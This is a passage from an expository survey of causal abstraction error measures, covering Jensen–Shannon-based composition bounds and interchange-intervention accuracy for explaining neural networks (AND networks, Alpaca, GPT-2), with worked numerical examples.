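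Averaging the logarithm of q/r under M instead of M′ makes a large difference here. The logarithm is −0.17 at temperature 1, 2.3 at temperature 2, and between 4.3 and 4.6 at every higher temperature. M″ is worst at these higher temperatures, but M′ gives them a probability of only 6.6 percent, so they get little weight in the second step's average, which is 0.39. Under M they have a probability of 23.5 percent, which raises the average to 1.30. Adding the 0.22 from the first step gives a total of 1.52.

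In this example the ratio q/r can't exceed 100, because M″ still gives M′'s prediction a weight of 1 percent. Rischel and Weichwald show that the ratio has no limit in general. Take three distributions over the whole numbers: a reference proportional to 1/n², a middle one proportional to 1/n³, and a simplest one equal to 1/2ⁿ. The logarithm of the ratio between the middle and simplest distributions grows roughly like n. The divergence for the second step, from middle to simplest, weights this logarithm by 1/n³, so its terms are about 1/n² and have a finite sum. The first step's divergence is also finite. But the divergence for both steps together includes the same logarithm weighted by 1/n², which gives terms of about 1/n, and their sum is infinite.

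The two finite divergences can also be made arbitrarily small while the total stays infinite. The proof moves both the reference and the simplest distribution almost all the way to the middle one. For the reference, it uses an ordinary mixture with the middle distribution. For the simplest distribution, it uses a weighted harmonic mean with the middle one, which keeps large numbers extremely improbable. An ordinary mixture would not work here, because even a small share of the middle distribution would limit the ratio, as the 1 percent does in the room.

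The same problem occurs when every divergence is finite. If we group all numbers from some N upwards into a single outcome, no divergence is infinite, but the divergence across both steps together grows without limit as N increases. For any tiny number and any huge number, there are three models on a finite scale for which each step's divergence is below the tiny number and the divergence across both steps together is above the huge one.

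### A distance based on guessing the source

Rischel and Weichwald replace the divergence with the Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and draws a sample from p if it lands heads and from q if it lands tails. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the sample gives about the coin. If m = (p + q)/2 is the average of the two distributions, it equals

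JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

with logarithms to base 2. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of this. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, since the sample then gives no information about the coin, and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

Comparing each distribution with the average keeps the divergence bounded. Since m is always at least half of p, the ratio p/m is at most 2 and its base-2 logarithm at most 1. An outcome that is common under M but almost impossible under M″ therefore adds at most half its probability under M to the divergence.

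For the two air conditioners, Rischel and Weichwald report distances of 0.2 for the first step and 0.22 for the second. The distance for both steps together is 0.37, less than the 0.42 obtained by adding the two. These figures use natural logarithms. On the scale from 0 to 1, they are about 0.24, 0.26 and 0.45.

The square root is essential because it makes the distance satisfy the triangle inequality, so going from p to r directly is never longer than going by way of q. Without the square root, the paper's figures become about 0.04, 0.05 and 0.14, and the total, 0.14, is again larger than the sum of the other two.

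### Transformations and their errors

To state a general theorem, Rischel and Weichwald need to define a simplification step. They consider causal models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, in which every variable has a mechanism that gives its probabilities for each setting of its direct causes. A transformation f from a model M to a model M′ has three parts:

- a variable map, which assigns every variable of M to a variable of M′ and leaves no variable of M′ without a counterpart,
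- a measurement function for each variable of M′, which computes its value from the values of its low-level variables,
- an intervention kernel for each variable of M′, which gives the probabilities of the low-level settings that carry out an intervention on it.

The first two parts make up a constructive abstraction map without unmapped variables, and the third is an intervention distribution. For example, the variable map sends the two kinds of cholesterol to one variable, total cholesterol, and the measurement function adds their levels. The intervention kernel describes the diets that doctors prescribe. Total cholesterol may be a good variable if they prescribe only diets with similar effects, but the same model has a larger error if they prescribe any diet that gives the right total.

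Nothing in this definition requires the two models to agree. Agreement is the job of the error. For a set S of high-level variables and values x for them, compare two distributions over all the variables of M′. One comes directly from M′ when somebody sets S to x. The other comes from drawing a low-level intervention from the kernel, running M under it, and applying the measurement functions to the result. Then

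error(f) = the largest Jensen–Shannon distance between the two, over all sets S and all values x

S can be empty, so the error also covers the case with no intervention. The comparison includes the variables in S, so a kernel that fails to set them to their intended values increases the error. In the room example, the worst intervention for each step is the one already described, with both settings at 100.

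This measure takes the worst case over high-level interventions and averages over the ways of carrying them out, like the last error formula that Beckers and colleagues proposed for El Niño. But Rischel and Weichwald compare distributions of outcomes, so they don't need to match contexts.

### Why the errors add up to a bound

Suppose that f leads from a low-level model to a middle one, and g from the middle model to a high-level one. The theorem concerns fg, the two transformations in a row:

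error(fg) ≤ error(f) + error(g)

For the proof, pick any high-level intervention and consider three ways to get a distribution over the high-level variables:

- H: run the high-level model under the intervention.
- B: draw a middle-level intervention from g's kernel, run the middle model, and translate the result with g's measurement functions.
- C: draw a middle-level intervention in the same way, then a low-level one from f's kernel, run the low-level model, and translate the result upwards twice.

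The error of fg is the largest distance between H and C. By the triangle inequality, d(H, C) ≤ d(H, B) + d(B, C). The distance from H to B is at most error(g), because that comparison defines error(g).

It remains to show that d(B, C) is at most error(f). Both B and C begin by drawing a middle-level intervention and end by applying g's measurement functions. They differ only in between, where B runs the middle model and C goes through the low-level one. By the definition of error(f), their results at this step are at most error(f) apart for any fixed middle-level intervention.

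Suppose someone receives a sample and has to work out whether it came from B or C. Applying g's measurement functions to the sample cannot make this easier, since anyone with the original sample could have applied them too. Not knowing which middle-level intervention came up doesn't help either, because even someone who knew it would face two distributions at most error(f) apart. So d(B, C) ≤ error(f), and d(H, C) ≤ error(g) + error(f). This holds for every high-level intervention, including the worst one, which proves the theorem.

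The Kullback–Leibler divergence also passes the second half of this proof, because further processing can't increase it. It fails only at the triangle inequality.

The proof also depends on error(f) being a maximum over every set of middle-level variables and every value, because an intervention on one high-level variable can become an intervention on several middle-level variables at once. A small average error would not by itself guarantee a small combined error. Suppose the middle model is completely wrong about one of its hundred interventions and right about the rest. With equal weights, its average error is 0.01, but if the high-level model's interventions always become the one the middle model gets wrong, the combined error can be 1.

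The sum of the errors is only an upper bound on the total error. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas describe a case in which the first and last of three models are identical and the middle one is different. The first step has a positive error, but the two steps together have none, because the second reverses the first. The bound also becomes useless if there are enough steps. If each of ten steps has an error of at most 0.1, the bound on the total is 1, which no Jensen–Shannon distance can exceed anyway.

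Rischel and Weichwald state the theorem in the language of category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Two arrows that meet end to end combine into one, the order in which a chain of arrows is grouped does not affect the result, and every object has an arrow to itself that changes nothing. Here the objects are causal models and the arrows are transformations between them. Each arrow's length is its error, and the theorem is that a combined arrow is never longer than the sum of its parts' lengths.

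### Changing the scale can break the bound

The proof uses only a few properties of the Jensen–Shannon distance, so any other distance with those properties would also work. The Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to be moved, satisfies the triangle inequality, but further processing can increase it. Rischel and Weichwald note that the measure proposed by Beckers and colleagues amounts to using the Wasserstein distance.

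Even a change of units can make the total error larger than the sum of the errors at each step. Suppose a first simplification gives temperatures that are always 1 degree Celsius too high, and a second step converts them exactly to Fahrenheit. The errors of the two steps are 1 and 0, but the final model is off by 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit because the conversion multiplies the first error by 1.8. The change of units doesn't affect the Jensen–Shannon distance, because giving the same outcomes new labels doesn't make two distributions easier to tell apart.

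The usual remedy is to allow only short maps, which never increase the distance between two points. The errors then add up under the Wasserstein distance too. If a measurement function can stretch distances by a factor of at most k, the same proof gives a bound of error(g) + k × error(f). This is the magnification that Beckers and colleagues found when an abstraction follows an approximation.

Unlike the Jensen–Shannon distance, the Wasserstein distance distinguishes small mistakes from large ones, but the modeller has to keep track of scales from one step to the next.

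### The recognition game

So far every error compares one model with another. Usually even the most detailed model in the chain is imperfect, and we ultimately care about how far the simplified model is from reality. Rischel and Weichwald connect the error between models to the distance from reality with a game that an experimenter could, in principle, play.

The game has two players and requires an implemented model, which is a causal model together with procedures for measuring its variables and physically carrying out its interventions. The causal model alone doesn't specify these procedures. For example, "set the temperature to t" might mean holding a lighter next to the thermometer or taping its needle in place.

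1. Player A chooses an intervention and tells player B.
2. A tosses a fair coin without showing it. On heads, A carries out the intervention in the real system and measures the variables. On tails, A draws their values from the model's prediction.
3. B sees the values and states a probability p that they are real.
4. B scores 1 + log₂ p if they are real and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if they are not. (The paper prints minus signs here, which would reward bad guesses.)

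B scores 0 by always answering ½, and 1 by recognising the source with certainty every time. B does best by stating the true probability given the values, which makes the expected score equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between reality and the model for that intervention. To find the worst case, A has to choose the intervention for which the model is easiest to distinguish from reality.

Suppose the real room behaves exactly like M, the model under test is M″, and A sets both air conditioners to 100. If B sees a temperature of 1, the best answer is 38 percent, because M″ predicts this temperature more often than the real room produces it. The best answer is 93 percent at a temperature of 2 and over 99 percent at 3. B's average score is 0.20, which is the square of the distance, 0.45. The average would be only 0.06 if the model under test were M′.

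A player with a poor strategy will score less than this. So a low score in a real experiment is evidence for the model only if B plays well, but a high score over many rounds is evidence against it however well B plays.

Once researchers have tested a detailed model M in this way, they can limit the error of a simplified model M′ without further experiments. Let e(M) be the best expected score against M under the worst intervention, and let ε be the error of the transformation from M to M′. Then

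√e(M′) ≤ √e(M) + ε

The argument is the same as before, with reality in place of the lowest model. For example, if the best score against the detailed model is 0.01 and ε is 0.24, then √e(M′) is at most 0.1 + 0.24 = 0.34, so the best score against the simplified model is at most 0.12.

This requires that the interventions and measurements of M′ be carried out through those of M. An experimenter has to intervene in M′ by choosing among M's interventions with the probabilities in the kernel, and measure it by measuring M's variables and applying the measurement functions. If a company later produces the same high-level intervention in a new way, the bound no longer applies. The bound is also one-sided. M is an approximation too, and Rischel and Weichwald point out that M′ may be closer to reality than M is, even if the transformation has a positive error.

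### Stacking simplifications and chaining mechanisms

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas prove that errors add up across a stack of models, each a simplification of the one below. They also give a counterexample showing that the same does not hold for a chain of causes inside a single model. A simplified model can be right about the effect of X on Y and the effect of Y on Z, but wrong about the effect of X on Z.

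In their low-level model, X affects Y, Y affects Z, and X also affects Z directly. The high-level model keeps all three variables and their values but leaves out the direct influence of X on Z. For example, suppose a staircase lamp, Z, is on when its two switches are in different positions. Somebody sets the first switch, X, up or down at random each evening, and a rod makes the second switch, Y, copy the first. The lamp is therefore always off.

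The high-level model is a simple chain. In it, Y copies X, and the lamp is on with a probability of one half whatever Y does. Now compare the effects of interventions:

| Intervention | Effect on | In the real staircase | In the chain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set X | Y | Y copies X | Y copies X | 0 |
| Set Y (without the rod) | Z | on half of the time | on half of the time | 0 |
| Set X | Z | always off | on half of the time | 0.56 |

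The second row has no error because X is still random when somebody sets Y by hand, so the switches differ half the time. Setting X moves both switches together, so the lamp stays off. The chain treats the position of X as noise in the lamp's mechanism, although X also determines Y.

A second counterexample concerns interventions on two variables at once. Suppose a timer, instead of the rod, puts both switches in the same random position each evening. The high-level model omits the timer and again predicts that the lamp is on half of the time. This prediction is correct if somebody sets only one switch, but wrong if somebody sets both, because the lamp's state is then certain.

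These results affect how much testing an abstraction needs. Without a rule for combining errors, an evaluator can't deduce the error for one pair of causes and effects from the errors for others, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of high-level variables. The researchers also consider a much smaller set of tests that checks each variable only against its direct causes. In the staircase, these tests are the first two rows of the table, so an evaluator who ran only them would find no error.

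Rischel and Weichwald's own error does detect the problem, because it compares all the variables together. When somebody sets Y to "down", the lamp is on equally often in the real system and in the chain. But the real lamp is on exactly when X is up, whereas the lamp in the chain is independent of X.

### Agreement for each component

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, study a stricter kind of exact abstraction. The usual definition requires two models to agree about the effects of interventions, and theirs also requires agreement about each component. Every mechanism in the high-level model must correspond to some part of the low-level model, so that translating the inputs and applying the high-level mechanism gives the same result as running that part and translating its output. If each component agrees, any combination of components agrees too, as in the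 AND gate with clean voltages.

For constructive abstractions, Lorenz and Tull prove that this stronger agreement depends only on how the low-level variables are grouped. Consider a search that starts from the group of a high-level variable and follows the causal arrows backwards, stopping at the groups of its direct causes. If all mechanisms are deterministic, the condition for agreement is that this search never reaches the group of any other high-level variable. The staircase chain fails this condition because the search back from the lamp stops at the second switch but reaches the first through the direct wire.

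If mechanisms can be random, the searches from two different high-level variables must not overlap at all. Suppose an input feeds an amplifier that drives two outputs, and the high-level model leaves out the amplifier and connects the input to each output directly. Both searches reach the amplifier. This overlap is harmless if the amplifier is deterministic, because giving each output its own copy would change nothing. But if the amplifier is noisy, the two copies would have separate noise, while the real outputs share the same noise.

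Researchers can therefore define this kind of abstraction without mentioning interventions, using only the mechanisms and the overall relation between inputs and outputs. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) had already treated exact abstractions as the arrows of a category, and Lorenz and Tull find that its definition, once corrected, describes the component-by-component kind. They note that the main examples in Beckers and Halpern's paper meet the stricter standard, but leave open whether most practical examples do.

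Lorenz and Tull's conditions all require exact equality. They leave approximate versions to future work, citing Rischel and Weichwald on how errors combine. Rischel and Weichwald already provide part of what an approximate version would need. They prove that if two successive mechanisms are each replaced, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the old and new combinations is at most the sum of the distances for the two mechanisms. This applies to chains inside a model, such as a row of noisy gates, provided that the comparison covers each mechanism with all of its inputs. In the staircase, the second switch's mechanism has an error of 0. The lamp's mechanism has an error of 0.56, because fixing both switches determines the real lamp's state, but the chain still gives the lamp a 50% chance of being on. The sum, 0.56, equals the error of the whole model.

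## Swapping internal states in neural networks: interchange accuracy

An experimenter can read and set every internal variable of a neural network exactly. These variables are numbers called activations. The network computes them in layers, each from weighted sums of the layer before, and training sets the weights. To explain a network, researchers propose a high-level model, usually a short algorithm, and then test whether the network works that way inside.

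It is hard to translate a network's activations into values of an algorithm's variables. Engineers know that 4.8 volts means 1 in the AND gate because they chose its voltage bands, but no one assigned a meaning to an activation of 0.45. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by using values from another run. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations in some internal part. Then they run it on a second input, the base, and replace the activations in the same part with the recorded ones. They make the matching swap in the algorithm, giving one of its variables the value it has for the source. If the internal part plays the same role as that variable, the network and the algorithm should give the same output. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which they do.

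### Six failures in 32 swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate the measure with a tiny network that computes AND. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for True and 0 for False, and it has two internal activations:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

A positive output counts as True and any other as False. The network gives the right answer for all four inputs:

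| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.5 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

In the proposed algorithm, V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is V₁ AND V₂. The hypothesis is that h₁ has the same causal role as V₁, and h₂ the same as V₂.

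When the base is (True, True) and the source is (False, True), swapping h₁ gives the network an h₁ of 0.05 and an h₂ of 0.55, so its output is −0.4, or False. The same swap in the algorithm sets V₁ to False and leaves V₂ True, so its output is also False.

Suppose the base is (False, True), the source is (True, False), and h₁ is swapped again. The network combines 0.45 with 0.5, which gives −0.05, or False. In the algorithm, the same swap makes both variables True, so it outputs True. The results differ because each activation also contains a little of the other input. When both inputs are True, these contributions of 0.05 push the network's output above zero, and the swap removes them. None of the network's four inputs produces the combination of 0.45 and 0.5, so testing it on those inputs would not reveal the problem.

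Four bases, four sources and two activations give 32 possible swaps. The network and the algorithm disagree on six, so the interchange accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%. A single training step on one of the failed swaps raised the accuracy to 100% without changing the network's answers to the four inputs.

For one high-level variable V and the part P of the network that is supposed to match it, the formula is

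interchange accuracy = (1/n²) × Σ_b Σ_s 1[ M_H(b, V ← V(s)) = κ(M_L(b, P ← P(s))) ]

The sums run over every pair of a base b and a source s, each drawn from the same n inputs. V(s) and P(s) are the values that V and P take on the source, κ turns the network's raw output into an answer, and 1[…] is 1 if the equation in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, h₁ and h₂ each score 13/16. A thousand inputs make a million pairs, so researchers usually test a random sample of them.

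The formula doesn't require knowing beforehand what the activations mean, because Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues build the abstraction map from the runs themselves. They translate an activation that occurs for some input into the value that the algorithm's variable has for that input. For h₁, 0.5 and 0.45 translate into True, and 0.05 and 0 into False. No other value has a translation. As Lorenz and Tull point out, even perfect agreement on such swaps is weaker than a constructive abstraction, because it covers only internal states that the network itself produces, not values such as h₁ = 0.3 or h₁ = 10.

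### What chance or a constant answer would score

A score of 81.25% is less impressive than it looks, because the algorithm outputs False after 24 of the 32 swaps, and a device that always outputs False would score 75%. If the swaps had no effect on the network's output, it would also score 75%, because they change the algorithm's output in only eight cases. The network's score is a quarter of the way from 75% to 100%.

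Even that small advantage is less than it seems. The algorithm outputs True for eight of the swaps, and the network outputs True for only two of those eight. In those two, the base and source inputs are both (True, True), so the swap changes nothing. No swap changes the network's output from False to True.

A network that always gives the most common answer has an interchange accuracy equal to that answer's share of the algorithm's outputs after the swaps. This is 50% if there are two equally common answers and 10% if there are ten. A score is hard to interpret without this figure.

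### Rotating the internal state before swapping

A low score may mean only that the experimenter swapped the wrong thing. Networks often spread one piece of information over many activations, each of which also carries part of something else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with another AND network:

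h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The network rotates the two inputs, treated as a point in the plane, by 20 degrees around the origin. Swapping h₁ from the source (True, True) into the base (False, True) gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or False, whereas the algorithm gives True. Two of the 32 swaps fail this way.

A distributed interchange intervention makes the same swap in a rotated coordinate system:

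1. Turn both internal states back by 20 degrees. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1).
2. Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (1, 1).
3. Turn the result forward again, to (0.60, 1.28), and let the network continue.

The output is now 0.08, or True, as in the algorithm. All 32 swaps succeed in these coordinates, so the algorithm is an exact abstraction after all. Distributed interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps that succeed.

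Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it by adjusting the rotation in small steps until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The network and the algorithm don't change. In one test, a network received two pairs of objects and decided whether both pairs matched or both differed. The algorithm had one variable for each pair. The best learned rotation scored 1.00, while the best alignment that a search found without rotation scored 0.60, and chance was about 0.50. The method depends on the restriction to rotations, since a sufficiently flexible map can score high on almost any network.

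A perfect score also doesn't establish what the swapped part contains. In a second experiment, a language model had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". One part of the model scored 1.00 when treated as the variable "the first word implies the second". But the researchers could split this part into pieces that carried the identities of the two words, with scores of up to 0.98, so it apparently held the two words rather than a finished judgement about them. When they tried the same split on the network that compares pairs, the score was only about 0.5, so that network does seem to store whether the objects match.

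### The Alpaca study of 2023

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this kind of search to a general-purpose language model with billions of parameters. It used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The task was to answer yes if an amount of money lay between two given limits and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

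The researchers compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. For each, they trained rotations at many places in the network and reported the best score. They also measured the score of a random rotation. The last column of the table rescales each result so that 0 is the score of a random rotation and 1 is Alpaca's own accuracy on the task.

| Algorithm | What its internal variables record | Score | Random rotation | Rescaled |
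|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 1.14 |
| Left and right boundary | that, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bracket identity | the two limits themselves | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 0.48 |

Random rotations score higher on the last two algorithms than on the first two, so the gap between the two pairs is larger than the difference in raw scores. A score can exceed the task accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the network into a state from which it gives the right answer.

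Transfer tests provide stronger evidence. A rotation trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.94 with those limits and 0.95 when the researchers changed them to $2.51 and $5.51. When the instruction asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", the two-boundary algorithm still scored 0.83. The researchers also searched an untrained network of the same design. The best score there was 0.69, compared with 0.66 for always giving the most common answer, and it fell to 0 in the transfer tests.

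On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the two-boundary algorithm scored 0.71. Wu and colleagues compare this with a task accuracy of zero and suggest that the network uses the same mechanism on these inputs but narrowly misses the right output. But in a yes-or-no task, 0.5 seems a fairer comparison than zero. Wu and colleagues also caution that a low score doesn't prove that an algorithm is absent. The search covers only rotations and only the algorithms that researchers thought to test.

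### Interchange accuracy as a special case

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues place interchange accuracy within a general definition, which they call approximate transformation. In the notation of the earlier sections, with the input included in the intervention I, it is

S over I drawn from P of [ Sim(τ(M_L(I)), M_H(ω(I))) ]

As in the logic gate example, P is the distribution over interventions, Sim compares two high-level states and S is the summary statistic. The paper's example uses a low-level model that adds whole numbers and a high-level model that adds only multiples of ten. The abstraction map rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 27 + 38 = 65, the low-level result becomes 60, but the high-level model adds 20 and 30 and gets 50. This error of 10 occurs whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. If all digits are equally likely, that happens 45% of the time, so the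 average distance is 4.5. Other choices of Sim and S would instead give the largest distance, which is 10, or the accuracy, which is 55%.

Interchange accuracy is the special case that averages right-or-wrong scores for the output, usually weighting every pair of base and source inputs equally. Each of these choices leaves out some information about how the causal model differs from the network.

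**The average.** The 32 swaps of the first AND network give three different errors, depending on how we combine them:

| How the swaps are combined | Error |
|---|---|
| Average over all swaps | 0.19 |
| Average for each value that the swap gives a variable, then the largest | 0.375 |
| Largest over all swaps | 1 |

The middle row follows the last formula that Beckers and colleagues gave for El Niño. To set V₁ to True, the experimenter can use (True, True) or (True, False) as the source. With four bases, this makes eight swaps, and three of them fail. No swap that sets V₁ to False fails, and the same holds for V₂. The last row is the worst-case error, which is also 1 for Alpaca's best algorithm, even though that algorithm scores 0.90.

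**Right or wrong.** All six failures of the AND network are near misses. Two have an output of −0.05 and the other four an output of exactly 0. If an output of 0 counted as True, the network would score 93.75%. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) connects such distances to accuracy for the case in which the high-level model is a simplified network that, like the original, gives every possible answer a numerical score. The margin is the lead of the original network's top answer over the runner-up. If the margin is more than 2ε and no answer's score differs by more than ε between the two networks, the top answer must be the same. Hence

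share of disagreements ≤ share of swaps with a margin of at most 2ε + share with a difference above ε

If 3% of swaps have such a small margin and 2% have such a large difference, at least 95% of the answers agree.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that interchange accuracy uses only the high-level model's output and ignores its variables, mechanisms and causal graph. Suppose an algorithm computes V₁, then V₂ from V₁, and then the answer. After a swap of V₁, the algorithm also gives a value for V₂, but the score does not check it. Two algorithms with different internal steps therefore get the same score if they give the same answers after every swap.

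Interchange accuracy depends on the distribution of swaps tested. If we leave out the eight swaps whose base and source are identical, the AND network's score falls from 81.25% to 75%. If we keep only swaps that should change the answer, it falls to 50%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to state the distribution of inputs and interventions behind every score. For an algorithm with many variables, swapping each with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5.

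An evaluator who wants to know a score to within ε with 95% confidence needs to sample about 1.84/ε² swaps, according to a standard bound that Asiaee uses. A precision of 0.03 takes about 2,050 swaps, and 0.01 takes about 18,400. The evaluator has to fix this number in advance, since stopping as soon as the score looks good would bias the result. An evaluator looking for failures may sample suspicious swaps more often, provided that those swaps get correspondingly less weight in the average.

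### Two ways to score 90 percent

A network with 1,000 possible inputs has a million possible swaps of a given part. If the algorithm mispredicts 100,000 of them, the score is 90%. The failures may be scattered, so that every base fails with about 100 of its 1,000 sources, or they may be concentrated in 100 bases that fail with every source, while the other 900 never fail. The overall score is the same in both cases, but counting the failures for each base separately would distinguish them.

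Which case is worse depends on the use. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that an explanation may have to be perfectly faithful on some kinds of input for safety reasons, while faithfulness matters less on others. If the 100 inputs are the dangerous ones, the explanation may be unsafe to rely on even with a score of 90%.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, also ask whether an explanation that scores 70% is mostly right or could be completely misleading. Earlier researchers looked for the largest set of inputs on which no swap fails, so a single failed swap ruled out a set. Pîslar and her co-authors instead allow different algorithms for different inputs.

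The first test case was GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, trained to add three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10. One candidate algorithm first computes X + Y and then adds Z. With the base (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 7), swapping the partial sum replaces 6 with 12, so the answer should change from 14 to 20. Other candidates add a different pair first, or keep one of the numbers separate until the end.

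Up to layer 4, the algorithms that keep a number separate scored well. By layer 11, only the finished total remained. In between, every algorithm with a real intermediate step was only partly accurate, and the scores changed gradually from layer to layer. The researchers concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs within the same layer.

One candidate scored perfectly at every layer. Its only internal variable is the total X + Y + Z, so it makes no claim about how the network gets there. They call it the trivial model and use it for inputs that nothing else explains. Their procedure is as follows:

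1. For each algorithm and each pair of inputs, test the swap in both directions and record a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. Set a minimum accuracy. For each algorithm, start with the inputs that have the most successful swaps, and add inputs for as long as the average score among them stays above the minimum.
3. Assign the largest of these groups to its algorithm, remove its inputs, and repeat.
4. Give any inputs left over to the trivial model.

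The strength of the combined explanation is the share of inputs that don't go to the trivial model. Strength trades off against accuracy. If every input goes to the trivial model, accuracy is 100% but strength is zero. Using one substantial algorithm for every input gives full strength, with whatever accuracy that algorithm has.

In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When the required accuracy was 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When it was 80%, single algorithms covered all the inputs, so combining them brought no gain. In the addition task, too, combinations had an advantage only at required accuracies of 90% or more.

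These percentages are shares of inputs, not of swaps. The procedure scores only swaps between inputs in the same group. If one algorithm covered half of the inputs and another a quarter, swaps within the two groups would make up 1/4 + 1/16, or about 31%, of all swaps. The combined explanation also lists which inputs belong to which algorithm but doesn't include a rule for assigning them.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for such a rule. They trained GPT-2 small to compute (p AND q) OR r, where p, q and r are simple comparisons that are each true half the time. At one place in the network, the variable "final answer" scored about 0.78. They then sorted the inputs into two groups by which swaps succeeded. Swaps nearly always worked within each group but often failed between them. p AND q was true in one group and false in the other, where the answer was therefore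 just r.

This would happen if that place in the network held only r. Swaps from a source in which r is true would always succeed. Other swaps would succeed only if p AND q had the same value in the base and the source, which happens 62.5% of the time if p and q are independent. The score would then be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81, close to the measured score. A simple classifier could predict the group of new inputs from p, q and r, so the failures were systematic. Li and colleagues then added p AND q to the algorithm as a separate variable and found a place in the network where it scored almost perfectly.

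## Low error obtained cheaply: a one-variable model and an untrained network

A high-level model can have a low abstraction error and still describe the system poorly. The model may keep so little information that it can't be wrong. The search for an abstraction map may be flexible enough to succeed with almost any network. Or the map may join two parts of the network that are ordinarily unrelated. Researchers have found examples of all three problems, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix the others.

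### A model with nothing to get wrong

*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* gives an invented example about lung cancer. In the detailed model, smoking causes tar deposits, which cause cancer. The probability of cancer is 10% if an experimenter makes somebody abstain from smoking and 34% if the experimenter makes them smoke. A second laboratory's simpler model has only two variables, smoking and health, and "health" is supposed to match lung cancer. It gives probabilities of 60% and 80% in the same two cases. Its error is 0.385, the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two models' predictions for non-smokers, calculated with natural logarithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error is about 0.46.

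Another model has one variable with one possible value. Every state of the detailed model translates into that value, so both routes around the square end in the same place and the error is 0. This model therefore has a lower error than one that connects smoking with health, even though it contains no information.

The usual error compares the two routes from the bottom left corner of the square to the top right. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas also allow routes that go down. A step down spreads the probability of a high-level value evenly over all the low-level values that translate into it. The four combinations of start and end give four measures. The last two columns of the table give the errors of the two simple models on the scale from 0 to 1, with smoking as the cause and cancer as the effect.

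| Measure | One route | Other route | Two-variable model | One-variable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | along the bottom, up | up, along the top | 0.46 | 0 |
| Interventional information loss | along the bottom | up, along the top, down | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | along the top | down, along the bottom, up | 0.46 | 0 |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | along the top, down | down, along the bottom | 0.46 | 0.25 |

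Only the two measures that compare results at the low level penalize the one-variable model. For a non-smoker, information loss compares the detailed model's 10% chance of cancer with the 50% chance obtained by mapping up to the single value, which erases everything about the patient, and back down. For superresolution consistency, mapping down from the single value makes smoking and not smoking equally likely. The detailed model then gives a 22% chance of cancer, which is again compared with 50%. The two-variable model has the same error on all four measures because it keeps every value of smoking and of cancer, so mapping up or down changes nothing.

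Information loss is the strictest of the four, never smaller than any of the others. This is because mapping a high-level value down and back up always returns the same value, but mapping a low-level value up and back down usually doesn't.

The one-variable model has the lower error on all four measures in the table, even the stricter ones, because an even chance is closer to 10% and 34% than the second laboratory's 60% and 80% are. The two-variable model is nearly right about how much smoking raises the risk (20 percentage points, against 24 in the detailed model), but this doesn't lower its error on any of the four measures. If the second laboratory corrected its probabilities to 10% and 34%, its model's error would be 0 on every measure, and information loss would clearly separate it from the one-variable model.

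### Which measure suits which task

Consistency is useful to someone who needs the same high-level result from either model. For example, a clinic may use a health index to decide which patients to send for further tests. If one laboratory computes the index from a detailed model and another from a simple one, the clinic should refer the same share of patients with either index.

Information loss matters when someone replaces a part of the detailed model that takes a lot of computation with the simple model and feeds the result back into the detailed calculation. The two superresolution measures are for users who start from a high-level intervention. Superresolution information loss is relevant if they want to know whether a detailed model would give the same high-level answer, and superresolution consistency is relevant if they need the answer in low-level terms, for instance because a program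 that recommends treatments works with detailed outcomes.

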